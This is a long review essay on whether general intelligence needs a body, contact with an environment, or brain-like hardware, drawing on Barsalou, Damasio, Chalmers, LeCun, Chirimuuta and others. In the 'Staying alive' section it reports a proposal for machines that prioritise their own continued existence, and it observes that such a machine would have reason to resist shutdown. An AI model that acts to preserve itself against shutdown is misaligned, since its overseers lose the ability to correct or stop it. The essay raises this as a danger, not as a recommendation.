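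The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou made the related argument in 1999 that even ordinary concepts such as "chair" stay perceptual. In his theory, which *Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (2015) discusses under the name of perceptual symbol systems, thinking about a chair partly means re-running the brain activity involved in seeing one and sitting on it. The traditional theory was that the brain turns the sight of a chair into an arbitrary symbol that keeps no trace of how the chair looked. Barsalou objected that nobody had explained how the brain does this, a difficulty that *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* calls the transduction problem.

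Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch went further in *The Embodied Mind* (1991). They argued that what an animal perceives depends on what it can do, so it does not take in a ready-made world. Dreyfus gives the example of a chair, which looks like something to sit on to creatures that get tired and have knees like ours, but not to a flamingo. Upbringing matters too, since people in traditional Japan would not have seen a chair as something to sit on.

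In the best-known experiment in this area, Richard Held and Alan Hein (1963) put pairs of kittens in a carousel. One kitten turned the carousel by walking, while the other rode in a basket and saw much the same things without controlling them. Only the kitten that walked learned to use its vision normally. Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024), in *Position: A Call for Embodied AI*, use the result to argue that AI should learn by acting. The experiment is good evidence about kittens but weaker evidence about learners in general, because neural networks can learn to recognise objects from photographs without moving.

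Much the same is true of the theories of concepts. Lakoff, Johnson and Barsalou describe how people acquire their concepts, but another system might acquire the same concepts differently. If many English phrases link "more" to "up", a language model can learn the link from those phrases. Varela, Thompson and Rosch do support the claim that intelligence needs a body in principle, but only because they take cognition to be a kind of bodily activity. Defining general intelligence as a capacity to learn and perform does not assume this. Evidence from people who lack a sense and from models that have no senses, discussed later, tests these theories more directly.

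### Staying alive

The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela based a theory of cognition on the way living things maintain themselves. A living cell constantly makes its own parts, including the membrane that holds them together, and it dies if it stops. Other things are good or bad for the cell according to whether they help it continue. A bacterium swims towards sugar, for example, but sugar counts as food only because the bacterium needs it to keep going. A thermostat has a target temperature, but it isn't harmed if the room gets cold.

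Similarly, the neurologist Antonio Damasio argued that people's decisions depend on feelings such as hunger and fear, which arise as the brain monitors the state of the body. His main evidence came from patients with brain damage. One of them, whom he called Elliot, had damage to part of his frontal lobes after an operation for a tumour. Elliot still did well on intelligence tests, but he felt very little and repeatedly made disastrous decisions about work and money.

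Paolo and colleagues apply the idea to language models, which sometimes make up plausible falsehoods. They argue that this happens because the models don't care about the truth, and propose machines that prioritize their own continued existence and their ties with people. Such a machine would learn to value truth because its mistakes would harm it. Fellous and colleagues suggest that mechanisms for sensing pain and pleasure could underlie artificial emotions, which might guide systems that are now purely cognitive.

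Elliot's case shows that human decisions break down when the brain loses access to feelings, but it does not show that every decision-maker needs feelings. A chess program plays to win because programmers gave it that goal, and having nothing at stake does not make it play worse. Broader tasks require a system to weigh many goals against one another, which is harder to specify than checkmate. But people can supply those goals too, through instructions and training.

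Having something at stake also doesn't require a physical body. Paolo and colleagues pick social media recommendation systems as existing software that comes close to their ideal. These systems have no bodies, but their survival depends on how well they hold people's attention, and they aren't known for promoting accurate information. The proposal has an obvious danger too, because a machine that puts its own existence first has a reason to resist being switched off.

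Maturana and Varela define cognition as something only living things have, which commits them to the view that general intelligence needs a body in principle. If their argument is instead read as being about what a system can do, it supports at most the claim that a generally intelligent system must, in practice, have something at stake, which is different from needing a body.

### Legs that walk by themselves

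In 1990 the engineer Tad McGeer described a pair of mechanical legs that walk down a gentle slope with no motor, sensor or computer. One foot stays on the ground while the machine tips forward over it, like an upside-down pendulum. The other leg swings forward like an ordinary pendulum until its foot lands, and then the legs swap roles. Each landing loses some energy, and the descent replaces it. The walk corrects itself because a step that is a little too long loses more energy on landing than the descent supplies, which makes the next step shorter.

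An ordinary walking robot has to calculate when to move each leg. In a passive walking machine, the length of the leg determines that timing. A uniform rod one metre long, hung from one end, takes about 0.8 seconds to swing from one side to the other, whatever it weighs. Rolf Pfeifer and Josh Bongard, who made the passive walker a standard example in robotics, argue that intelligent behaviour comes from the body as well as the controller, and that a well-shaped body reduces the computation the controller has to do.

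Michael Bennington, a contributor to the report by Fellous and colleagues, points out that animals' bodies also handle some low-level control outside the central nervous system. When a running animal hits a bump, for instance, its springy muscles start to steady the leg before any nerve signal could arrive.

This is a strong argument for designing robots' bodies with care, but it supports only the weakest kind of need, because motors and a fast computer can make even a badly shaped leg walk, though with more energy and computation. Similarly, Paolo and colleagues cite robotics work in which closer integration of control and body improved energy efficiency. These savings apply only to physical tasks, not to tasks such as proving a theorem.

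### Recent versions of the claim

Fellous and colleagues make one of the most direct recent statements of this case in a 2026 workshop report, where they hypothesise that embodiment is "necessary (but not necessarily sufficient)" for generally intelligent agents. They observe that all agreed examples of intelligence have bodies, and they also argue from evolution. If intelligence is behaviour that lets an organism learn and survive in a changing environment, then octopuses and chimpanzees clearly have some, and human abilities developed from abilities like theirs. In the report's introduction they are more cautious, writing only that interactions between brain and body "might" be a missing link.

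The same report suggests that a body may turn simulated general intelligence, which language models may already show, into actual general intelligence. This concedes a lot to the view that general intelligence doesn't need a body. If general intelligence is a capacity to perform, the simulated and actual kinds are the same for much of what people do with their minds. For example, a simulated proof of a theorem is a proof. The two do differ for physical tasks such as making dinner, because a simulated meal can't be eaten.

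Paolo and colleagues call embodied AI the necessary next step towards general intelligence, and expect language models to be one component of it. But they count anything that perceives its environment, acts on it and learns from it as embodied. Their example is an intelligent router, a device that directs traffic in a telecommunications network and learns from the traffic. It doesn't move or handle anything. Their definition therefore requires continuous interaction with an environment, and a body is one way to provide that.

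In June 2025, the online magazine The Gradient published *AGI Is Not Multimodal*, an essay by Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student at Brown University. The essay is partly a reply to an experiment in which researchers trained a network on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello and found that they could read the position on the board from the network's internal activity. Some took this as a sign that language models build a model of the world in the same way. Spiegel objects that Othello, unlike a physical task such as sweeping a floor, is a game of symbols that people can play with pen and paper.

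Spiegel also suspects that what looks like a model of the world is often a collection of rules of thumb. The Othello network had apparently learned to treat one square as empty unless its name came before another square's in the list of moves, a rule that does not hold in every game. Similarly, a language model could reject the sentence "The fridge is in the apple" because of how the two nouns are used in text, without representing their sizes. Spiegel expects that combining separate models of text, images and action will not be a feasible route to human-level intelligence in the near term, and would rather start from interaction with an environment.

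A machine does need something to hold the broom if it is to sweep floors, but the controller could still be an ordinary program. Whether a machine also needs a body to *learn* what it would have to know is a separate question, and the Othello example doesn't settle it. Spiegel's conclusion also depends on a definition of general intelligence that includes repairing cars and preparing food.

### The argument from known examples

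Probably the most widely used argument that intelligence needs a body is that every agreed example of it has one. But every agreed example is also made of living cells, needs a supply of chemical energy, and descends from other living things. By the same reasoning, intelligence would require living cells and no robot could ever be intelligent, which few of the people who recommend robots would accept.

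The examples are also not independent. All known animals share a common ancestor, and evolution could not produce a brain without a body to feed it and carry it around. So we would see the same pattern whether or not intelligence needs a body. In 1940 every good chess player had a body, but computers now play chess well without one.

The list also includes only agreed examples of general intelligence. Language models, the obvious candidates for intelligence without a body, are missing because people disagree about them, so citing the list against them assumes the answer. The known examples do give a reason to take bodies seriously, but to show that a body is required, supporters have to explain what it contributes that nothing else could. Their case therefore depends on the arguments about grounding, skill and survival.

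### Would a simulated body do?

Several of those who argue for a body would accept a simulated one. Fellous and colleagues, whose definition allows for a simulated body, recommend realistic artificial bodies in physically realistic artificial worlds. Paolo and colleagues expect developers to shift from collecting data to building simulators, in which machines would train and take tests. Dreyfus did object to a modelled body, but on the grounds that nobody could make it detailed enough.

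Brooks wanted engineers to test complete robots in the real world from the start, because in a simplified world it is easy to build a part that works only thanks to the simplification. Dreyfus made a similar complaint about Pengi, a 1980s program that played a video game about penguins kicking blocks of ice. Its programmers had decided in advance everything that could matter in the game, so the program never had to work that out for itself.

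This is a serious objection to small simulated worlds, but it weakens as simulations get richer, and it doesn't apply at all to an environment that nobody designed for the purpose, such as the internet. Anyone who accepts a good enough simulation has also given up the claim that the body must be physical. They still require a world that responds to the machine's actions and can surprise it.

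## The case that it needs contact with a world but not a body

If a simulated body in a simulated room would be enough for general intelligence, perhaps a machine needs no body at all. Ma and Narayanan think it can do without one, but that it needs an environment that responds consistently to its actions. In their view, websites and files can be such an environment. Others agree that a body is unnecessary but disagree about how much contact with a world a machine needs, with answers ranging from none to far more than text can provide.

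### Four properties of intelligence

Ma and Narayanan start from five published definitions of intelligence. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, for example, define it as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and François Chollet defines it as the efficiency with which a learner turns experience into new skills. Ma and Narayanan argue that an agent with four properties would meet all five definitions, and that software could have each property.

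An agent needs motivation, meaning that it has to treat some states of its environment as better than others. A network that has learned only which words tend to follow others has no reason to do this, so the ranking has to come from somewhere else, such as people who rate its answers. Damasio tied goals to the needs of a living body, as did Maturana and Varela. Ma and Narayanan reply that staying alive is just a long and difficult goal in a changing world, and that a hard enough goal in a complex enough digital world would demand the same abilities.

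They think prediction is the only one of the four that requires no grounding. Language models learned to predict text so well that they can pass for people in conversation.

Understanding causes requires action. Suppose a website slows down whenever one of its log files gets large. The file may be slowing the site, or a rush of visitors may be causing both. An agent that only watches may never find out which, but one with access to the server can delete the file and see whether the site speeds up. The agent needs an environment with stable rules to run this test, but it doesn't need a body.

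The last property is learning from experience, which requires a way to tell good results from bad ones and a method for getting more of the good ones. Programs have learned by trial and error to play Go better than any person, in an environment containing only the game. Ma and Narayanan also count changes an agent makes outside itself as learning, so a language model with fixed weights would learn from experience if it kept useful notes in a file. This standard is generous, since a person who could not form new memories would be seriously handicapped even with a notebook.

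### An agent told to make money

Ma and Narayanan then imagine such an agent, a language model that runs on a server, browses the internet, keeps its memory in files and writes its own tools. A human helper gives it goals, answers its questions and does things for it when asked, such as passing a website's check for bots. The helper only follows instructions, so all the ideas must come from the agent.

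The helper asks the agent to earn a sum of money by a deadline. The agent might offer to fix other people's code, process data for them or sell small programs of its own. It finds websites for this work, asks the helper to verify an identity and transfer the money, and tracks which kind of work pays best. Then it does more of that work or tries something new. Ma and Narayanan assume that computing costs almost nothing, so the example is about what is possible, not what would be profitable.

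The helper has a body, which is a slight problem for the argument that intelligence doesn't need one. But company directors also rely on other people to do physical work, and people still credit the directors with the strategy. A more serious problem is that the example uses work that already suits language models. If the helper told the agent to earn the money by running a restaurant, the agent would have to explain how to thicken a sauce and judge the result from the helper's descriptions. Critics doubt that it could learn to do this well.

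### How much depends on the definitions

Ma and Narayanan conclude that intelligence does not need a body but does need grounding. Their argument for the first claim is better. If the four properties are enough for intelligence, and software can have them, then a body is unnecessary. To show that grounding is necessary, they also have to show that nothing can be intelligent without the properties that depend on grounding. They point out that prediction alone would not meet any of the five definitions. This proves their claim only if everything intelligent beyond prediction requires grounding, and it isn't obvious that proving a theorem in one's head does.

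The first conclusion also has a gap, because the four properties come in degrees. A small program that learns to solve a maze has a goal, predicts where each turn leads, learns what its moves cause and improves with practice, but it is not generally intelligent. To be generally intelligent, an agent needs the four properties to a high degree and in many environments. Ma and Narayanan elsewhere describe intelligence as mastery of one's own environment. If that environment is the internet, physical skill isn't part of intelligence, almost by definition. Anyone who counts cooking as part of general intelligence will reject that conclusion.

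Ma and Narayanan's argument depends less on how they define embodiment. Taken literally, their definition, "spatial presence in the physical world", covers any computer, so they have to add that the agent is the computation and not the machine. *A Roadmap for Embodied and Social Grounding in LLMs* (2024) uses a more demanding definition, in which the body must play an active part in thinking. The online agent clearly has no such body, so their argument still holds. It would fail under the very loose definition that Paolo and colleagues use, which counts even a router that learns from its traffic as embodied. But the online agent would then be embodied too, so the disagreement would only be about what to call embodied.

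Ma and Narayanan concede most about physical intuition, the everyday sense of how things fall, slide and break. They think a body is unnecessary in principle even here, because networks have learned something about gravity from images alone. But they call this way of learning extremely inefficient, and allow that bodily experience may be the only tractable one. They expect artificial intelligence to arise first through embodiment for a different reason, which is that a rich and consistent simulated world is hard to build. So far the opposite has happened, since the machines that solved famous mathematical problems in 2026 have no bodies. One likely reason is that programming tools and the internet already existed, so nobody had to build a world for them.

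### Thinkers with no senses

Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, defends a stronger claim, that there could be sophisticated thinkers with no senses. He argues against the thesis that a thinker must have had the capacity to sense at some point. Someone who loses every sense and goes on thinking is not a counterexample to this thesis. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, isn't one either, because the senses include touch and the feeling of one's own body. Thomas Aquinas accepted the thesis for humans but thought that angels could think without senses. Chalmers is interested in all possible thinkers because AI systems aren't human.

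In the eleventh century, the philosopher Avicenna imagined a man who comes into existence fully grown, floating in space, with his eyes covered and his limbs apart so that he feels nothing. Avicenna thought the man would still know that he existed. But the man has senses that he isn't using, so Chalmers imagines a "pure thinker", such as an AI system that has never had senses or even mental images. It starts with arithmetic, judges that one plus one is two, and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. No step of the usual proof depends on what anything looks or feels like. The proof is to multiply together the primes on any finite list and add one. Dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of one, so the list must be missing a prime.

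Chalmers argues that pure thinkers are possible unless something shows otherwise, since the description seems to make sense. However, an undiscovered fact about what thinking is could rule them out. Someone who knows no chemistry can imagine water without hydrogen, even though such water is impossible. Similarly, thinking might turn out to depend on sensing. Chalmers considers five theories that could imply this, and replies that only their weak versions, which concern *some* thoughts, are plausible.

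| Theory | Strong version, which would rule out pure thinkers | Chalmers's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Concept empiricism | Every concept consists partly of sensory experience | This is plausible for "red" but not for "two" |
| Externalism | Every thought depends partly on links to the thinker's surroundings | The standard arguments work for "water" but leave "two plus two is four" untouched |
| Extended mind | All thinking takes place partly in tools such as notebooks | The original argument for the theory assumes that some thinking does not |
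| Embodied mind | All thinking consists partly of bodily processes | Recent reviews of the evidence favour the weak version |
| Enactive mind | All thinking consists partly of physical action | Arithmetic may require mental acts, but probably not bodily ones |

These replies are brief, and Chalmers admits that they are not conclusive. But he usefully suggests that anyone who insists that real thinking has a hidden link to the senses can call what the machine does "schminking" instead. A machine that schminks would still work out its proofs, which is what matters for general intelligence understood as a capacity to learn and perform.

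Chalmers grants that a pure thinker could not fully understand "red", "painful" or "loud", or know how to ride a bicycle. It could describe space mathematically but might lack the ordinary idea of space that comes from perception. It also could not think about Barack Obama in particular, because nothing would connect its thoughts to him. Adding language would fix some of this, though the system still would not fully understand "red". If it read many sentences about Obama, it could think about him much as people think about someone they know only from newspapers, because the writers' use of the name traces back to him.

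A pure thinker with no input would fall well short of general intelligence, because nobody could give it a task and it could learn only from its own reasoning. Chalmers's argument is a good reason to reject the claim that all thought needs senses in principle, but a machine can't learn many different tasks without some source of information about them.

### A child's eyes and a model's text

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks for image recognition and founder of the company AMI Labs, thinks the source has to be much richer than text. He opposed Chalmers in a March 2023 debate, NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness' *Do Language Models Need Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?*, and has since repeated one argument many times. His version at a Paris conference in July 2026, as reported in French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*, was "A four-year-old has seen as much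 training data as the biggest LLMs."

IT之家's Chinese news report of 30 November, *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), gives LeCun's full calculation. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), at about three bytes each. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carried about two megabytes a second in that time. LeCun puts both totals at about 100 terabytes.

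The multiplication is roughly right, but LeCun used very different numbers two years earlier, according to Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*.

| | March 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 10 trillion tokens × 2 bytes = 20 terabytes | 20–30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes = 60–90 terabytes |
| Vision | 20 megabytes a second × 16,000 hours = 1,150 terabytes | 2 megabytes a second × 16,000 hours = 115 terabytes |
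| Vision compared with text | 58 times as much | 1.3 to 1.9 times as much |

Part of the change comes from more training text, but most of it comes from LeCun's estimate of the optic nerve's data rate, which is now ten times lower. He now assumes one byte a second for each of a million fibres per eye, as he explains in *AI for the Real World* in an interview with Gamble, an investor in his company.

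The 2024 version of the comparison suggested that language models get far too little data. Now that the two amounts are about equal, LeCun's conclusion that text alone will never produce human-level AI has to rest on what the data contain. Byte counts are a poor guide to content, since by this count a child who stares at a blank wall for an hour takes in over seven gigabytes, as much as thousands of books. Fridman made the related objection in 2024 that language is already highly compressed. LeCun replied that people plan most physical actions without words, so much of what they know never gets into text.

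Children do learn language from far fewer words than language models do. *AI Learning Efficiency* deliberately estimates high, assuming a child hears 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day, and still arrives at only 105 million words by the age of four. A language model is trained on about 200,000 times as many. Vision may explain part of the difference, but evolution may also have given children a better way of learning. People blind from birth, whom a later section discusses, learn to talk without any of LeCun's 100 terabytes of visual data.

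LeCun's own work complicates the claim that text is too poor. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) study networks that learn from pairs, such as two photographs of one scene or two captions for it. Each network learns an internal map that places the members of a pair close together. Balestriero and LeCun prove that, under idealised conditions, a network that sees only captions and one that sees only photographs learn the same map, apart from a rotation.

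They also trained a small network on the texts that accompany 940 million web images, and compared its map with that of an image network. On average, 1.8 of an item's ten nearest neighbours were the same in both maps, compared with 1.5 for a language model about 660 times larger. The overlap is small, and sighted people presumably wrote most of the texts. But the result suggests that text contains more about the visible world than language models extract from it, so part of the problem may be how these models learn.

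### Learning to predict the world

As an alternative, LeCun proposes a "world model", which predicts the next state of the world from its current state and a possible action (LeCun and Manyika, 2026, *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation). A machine with a good world model can plan by trying out actions in the model until it finds a sequence that leads to its goal.

Learning such a model from video is difficult because most details are unpredictable. If someone lets go of a pen balanced on their hand, it will fall, but nobody can tell in which direction. A network that has to predict every pixel of the next frame produces a blurry average of the possibilities. LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) instead converts each part of the video into an abstract summary and predicts the next summary. The network learns to leave out unpredictable details because they make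 the summaries harder to predict.

None of this requires the machine to have a body. In 2024 LeCun said that intelligence needs grounding in some reality, but added: "It doesn't need to be physical reality. It could be simulated." A network can also learn from existing videos. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, LeCun says that AMI's video models can already detect physically impossible events. If so, a model can learn some physics just by watching.

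Ma and Narayanan think an agent has to act to understand causes, but LeCun points to astronomy, where people learned to predict the planets without being able to move them. LeCun doesn't think watching is always enough, though, and gives the example of eight-month-old babies who throw toy after toy from a high chair to see whether each one falls.

In *Experience Grounds Language* (2020), Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues put more weight on acting. They list five "World Scopes" that a language learner might have access to: a small collection of texts, all the text on the internet, sights and sounds, the ability to act, and life among other people. Each is meant to include the ones before it. To show why sights and sounds are not enough, they ask whether a ceramic plate or a paper one would make a better frisbee. They expected a system that had watched endless video to get this wrong, because it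 had never thrown anything. Similarly, a video shows that oranges and baseballs are both round, but someone who picks them up also notices that they weigh about the same.

Bisk and colleagues count action in a simulated house as embodiment, so they don't require a physical body either. Their examples are about physical objects, though, so a simulator would have to model weight and air resistance accurately. Bisk and colleagues also assume that nobody has written down the answers. But text contains plenty about what makes a frisbee fly, and a later section covers measurements of how well language models use such text.

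### Do software agents already have enough contact?

A programming agent writes some code, runs it, reads the error message, changes a line and runs it again. The error message comes from the computer and can contradict what the agent expected. By Ma and Narayanan's standards, this is contact with a world. The agent perceives and acts, the rules are consistent, and passing a test is a sign that it has done well. If it suspects that one line is causing a crash, it can remove the line and see whether the crash stops. Similarly, when Claude wrote its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a proof checker tested the work, and Claude could not change the result by arguing.

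This kind of contact can also affect training. LeCun and Manyika note that when a language model's outputs are programs or proofs, a computer can run and check them, and the system can use the results to improve. A model trained this way learns from the effects of its actions as well as from what people wrote.

Bisk and colleagues offer tests for their scopes, and a software agent can pass the test for the fourth scope, action, while failing the one for the third, sights and sounds. A learner has not reached the fourth scope if someone could list all its possible actions and their consequences. Nobody could do that for an agent that can write any program, since no general method can tell even whether a program will ever stop. A learner has not reached the third scope if it can succeed without perceiving sights or sounds, and many programming agents can. This mismatch is possible because the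 scopes combine the richness of what a learner perceives with its freedom to act, and the two can vary separately.

LeCun is less impressed by software agents. He told Gamble that language models are "completely incapable" of predicting the consequences of their actions, and that reliable agents need this ability. He makes an exception for code and mathematics, where he thinks reasoning largely consists of handling symbols. That exception covers much of what people do on computers. An agent that fixes a bug on purpose must also have had some idea of what its change would do.

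In software, an agent can also often use trial and error instead of predicting what its actions will do. It can try a change on a copy of a program and discard the copy if the change fails. That doesn't work if the agent deletes the only copy of a database, and it rarely works in a kitchen, where the agent can't undo breaking a glass.

The contact is also uneven. An agent that works on a server can connect the word "file" to things it opens, changes and deletes. It can connect "kettle" only to what people have written about kettles, unless it also gets images or can ask someone. Such an agent has enough contact for work with software, and perhaps for much office work. But it learns very little there about heat, weight and friction, so anyone who thinks general intelligence includes skill with physical things will want it to have at least a realistic simulator as well.

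## The case that it needs brain-like hardware

The arguments for a body, or for contact with a world, leave open what the machine should be made of. Chirimuuta has given one of the most developed recent arguments that general machine intelligence needs brain-like hardware. She grants that a digital computer could in principle do everything a brain does, but argues that nobody could feasibly build one that does.

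### Practical medium dependence

Chess is medium independent because wood, ink and voltages will all do. Chirimuuta thinks this notion is of little use for predicting what AI can achieve, because it ignores cost. Charles Babbage designed mechanical computers in the nineteenth century, and in principle a machine of that kind could run Microsoft Word. In practice nobody could make one big and fast enough. Chirimuuta therefore defines a stricter property. What a system can do is *practically* medium independent if there is a formal description of the system that meets two conditions:

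1. People can feasibly implement the description in a fundamentally different material.
2. The description is rich enough to account for all the abilities that scientists have observed in the system.

"Fundamentally different" means a large difference in chemistry, such as the one between silicon and living cells. "Feasibly" means with resources that people can reasonably expect to have, excluding speculative technology. If no description meets both conditions, the system is practically medium dependent.

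Most computers are practically medium independent. For example, some old analog machines calculate with a rotating metal disc, but a rigid plastic disc would work just as well. Chirimuuta thinks engineers could even build the equivalent of a modern digital computer from a different class of chemicals, though it would be very difficult and the result would be less efficient. She expects quantum computers to be practically medium dependent, because no ordinary computer could match their speed.

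Chirimuuta puts the brain in the same category as quantum computers. A standard neural network is simple enough to run on GPUs, but it captures at best the electrical signals in a brain area. It leaves out the chemistry, including processes that control learning, so it can't account for everything the area does. A model that included all the relevant molecules might, but it would take too much computing power to run. Chirimuuta imagines a brain simulation that would need "a data centre the size of Asia".

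There could still be a description between these extremes that is detailed enough to capture the brain's abilities but simple enough to simulate in practice. Neuroscientists disagree about whether such a description exists, and Chirimuuta's main argument is a reason to think it doesn't.

### Sheep, fences and the cost of signals

Neurons take a lot of energy and material to build and maintain. Large nervous systems help animals survive, but an animal that wastes energy has to find more food. Evolution therefore favoured brains that could do a lot of signalling with limited energy and material.

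If an observer can distinguish 32 angles of a forearm, each position conveys five bits (binary digits), compared with one bit when the arm is only ever up or down. But the code that uses angles is harder to transfer to something other than an arm. Any lamp with a switch can replace an arm that is either up or down, while an arm that signals by its angle needs a replacement with just as many distinguishable positions. If the code also uses how the elbow bends and how fast the arm swings, hardly anything but another arm will work.

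Chirimuuta (2024), in *The case against medium independence*, makes the same point with a flock of sheep whose positions on a hillside carry messages. A designer could build electric fences to keep the sheep on fixed paths. The fences need material and power, but goats could then replace the sheep without any change to the code. The designer could instead let the sheep roam and slowly develop a code that suits how they move, which depends on terrain, weather and hunger. This uses fewer resources and conveys more, but the code would not work with goats, because they roam differently.

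The voltage of a transistor in a digital computer could take many values, but the code uses only two ranges, and engineers spend money and energy on keeping other physical effects from interfering, for example by adding cooling fans. Brains had no evolutionary pressure to develop such safeguards, because nobody was going to reprogram them or move their programs to another machine. They evolved to use processes that already kept cells alive. According to the neuroscientists Peter Sterling and Simon Laughlin, whom Chirimuuta cites, most signalling in the brain consists of chemical reactions that act over short distances and use little energy. Spikes use more energy, and the brain needs them for signals that have to travel far or arrive at a precise time.

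Chirimuuta concludes that the brain's abilities depend on a great many of its physical details. A model simple enough to run in silicon will have to leave most of them out, so it will miss some of those abilities.

The claim that evolution had to save energy is hard to dispute. The argument is weaker when it moves from how the brain works to what other machines can do. The code of the roaming sheep may be impossible to transfer to goats, but someone who only wants the messages to arrive can send them by radio. The argument also lacks an estimate of how much computation it would take to simulate the chemical signals in a neural circuit, which Chirimuuta suggests researchers could make. Such an estimate would show whether the obstacle is today's energy supply or a need for resources on a cosmic scale. Without it, there is good reason to expect a digital copy of a brain to use much more energy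 than the original, but not enough evidence to say whether that would make the copy infeasible.

### What the conclusion rules out

Chirimuuta concludes that "human-like AGI [artificial general intelligence] running on digital hardware is not feasible". She uses "human-like AGI" to mean a system that has the whole integrated set of human capacities, including consciousness and understanding, and achieves them by approximating the brain's supposed algorithms on a digital machine.

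This claim is only about human-like AGI. A machine that performed every task well without being conscious would not be human-like in this sense, nor would one that reached human abilities by a method of its own. Chirimuuta says that artificial neural networks may come to have, or may already have, an "alien" form of information processing that people might want to call intelligence.

The argument also counts against most neuromorphic chips. They typically copy the brain's spikes but, like standard neural networks, leave out its chemistry, and most use conventional silicon technology. Some researchers have tried materials closer to those of the brain, such as membranes containing structures like ion channels, the pores that let charged atoms in and out of a neuron. But these membranes aren't alive. If Chirimuuta is right, the only feasible route to human-like AGI is to engineer living tissue,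 which she calls unrealistic for now. She does think engineers can learn from the brain how to build more efficient computers.

### The price of being programmable

Chirimuuta draws on *The brain-machine disanalogy* (1989), in which Conrad argued that the main difference between brains and machines is that brains can evolve and machines can be programmed. A programmer can write code for a chip without seeing it, because each instruction does exactly what the manual describes. To guarantee this, engineers have to suppress all other interactions between the chip's parts. Evolution can make use of such interactions in living things. A slightly different protein may make a neuron behave slightly differently, and if the change helps, it spreads. A slight change to a computer program is more likely to make it crash.

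Conrad accepted that a programmable machine could simulate this flexibility, but thought it would need too many resources to match a brain's abilities. The success of neural networks counts against that prediction. A small change to one weight changes the network's output slightly, which makes it possible to train the network step by step. GPUs simulate this kind of flexibility for billions of weights, probably very inefficiently, and the resulting models have solved problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve. Programmable machines do use extra resources, but this has not kept them from doing research-level reasoning.

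### Analog and digital signals

Chirimuuta cites Sarpeshkar's *Analog Versus Digital* (1998) for the claim that analog signals can use much less power than digital ones. Analog signals need little power when rough values are enough, but the power required rises quickly with precision. Doubling the number of levels that a receiver can distinguish on one analog wire requires halving the noise relative to the signal, which typically takes about four times the power. A digital system can double the number of levels by adding one more wire.

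Sarpeshkar concluded that the most efficient system mixes analog and digital computation and spreads it over many wires, each with a suitable signal-to-noise ratio. He thought the brain probably works this way.

This supports Chirimuuta less than she suggests. In the 2024 essay, she cites Sarpeshkar for the view that medium independence is never the resource-efficient solution. But the digital part of the mixture saves resources by discarding detail. For example, a spike either happens or doesn't, so a distant neuron can detect it even if its exact voltage has changed on the way. Chirimuuta accepts that the need to control noise limits how many physical properties a brain can use. But if evolution discarded some of the detail, a simplified description of the brain might capture more than she expects.

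Silicon also has physical properties that circuits can exploit. *Efficient precise computation with noisy components* (Sarpeshkar, 1997) describes an analog chip modelled on the cochlea, the part of the inner ear that turns sound into nerve signals. The chip processed sounds over a millionfold range of intensity, using less than half a milliwatt. The real cochlea is still far better, handling a trillionfold range on an estimated few tens of microwatts, but the chip is evidence that a nonliving circuit can save energy by using the physical properties of its material.

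### The brain's chemical signals

*Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (Cao, 2022) gives much of the evidence that brain chemistry matters. Philosophers who think the brain's material is unimportant often imagine replacing its neurons one at a time with chips that have the same inputs and outputs. They suppose that once the whole brain is silicon, its owner would still talk as before.

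This is harder to believe because each neuron senses many different chemicals as well as firing spikes. One of these chemicals is ATP, which supplies energy inside cells and also carries signals between brain cells. ATP can break down into adenosine, which has other effects on neurons. Coffee keeps people awake largely by blocking these effects. Astrocytes, a type of brain cell that does not fire spikes, release chemicals that influence neurons, and in fruit flies they directly control some startle responses. A chip that replaced a neuron would have to detect and release the right chemicals, and change with experience as the neuron would have.

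A computer could simulate the chemistry instead, but Cao points out that simulating even the interaction of two proteins for less than a millisecond takes a massive amount of computation. That is a good reason to doubt that anyone will simulate a whole brain molecule by molecule, but a simulation may not need that much detail. An engineer can calculate the pressure in a tyre without tracking each air molecule, and a model of the brain might similarly need only the concentration of adenosine in each small region. Nobody knows how much of the brain's chemistry can be summarised like this without losing something important.

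The philosopher Paul Thagard made a more general argument about energy in 2022, which Chirimuuta describes as a forerunner of her own. He argued that even if human thinking is a kind of computation, other materials may need too much energy to carry it out. The energy needed does differ between materials, but a data centre can draw on a power station, so machines don't face the limit that having to find food placed on the brain's evolution.

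### Programs that die with their hardware

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, suggested a similar idea as an engineering proposal in a 2022 paper. In what he called mortal computation, a network would learn to use the peculiarities of one particular analog chip, including those its makers don't know about. The chip could then run on very little power and be made less precisely. But the network's weights would be useful only on that chip, so what it had learned "dies with the hardware", a phrase quoted in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (Kleiner, 2024).

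One difficulty is training such a chip. Engineers usually train neural networks by backpropagation, which starts from an error in the output and works backwards to calculate how much each weight contributed to it. That requires an accurate model of what the circuits did, and nobody has one for a chip with unknown peculiarities. Hinton's paper proposes an alternative in which each layer of the network adjusts its own weights so that it responds strongly to real data and weakly to fake data. The layer doesn't need a model of the hardware.

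Kleiner points out that mortal computation can mean either ordinary computation whose details no outside programmer fully knows, or computation that depends on physical properties that take it beyond what a Turing machine does. Hinton's aim of saving power requires only ordinary computation on an imperfectly known chip. In that case, mortal computation is a way to run intelligence on less power, and a digital machine might do the same things using more.

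Ororbia and Friston (2023), in *Mortal Computation*, put more weight on the idea and call it a crucial pathway to artificial general intelligence. Part of their case is that a chip that computes where it stores its weights saves the energy needed to move them. They also think, much as Maturana and Varela did, that intelligence is closely connected to the effort to go on existing. But a digital program can also cease to exist, if someone deletes every copy, so this argument does not favour any particular hardware. Ororbia and Friston write only that general intelligence "may" require mortal computation, and they admit that such programs could be brittle.

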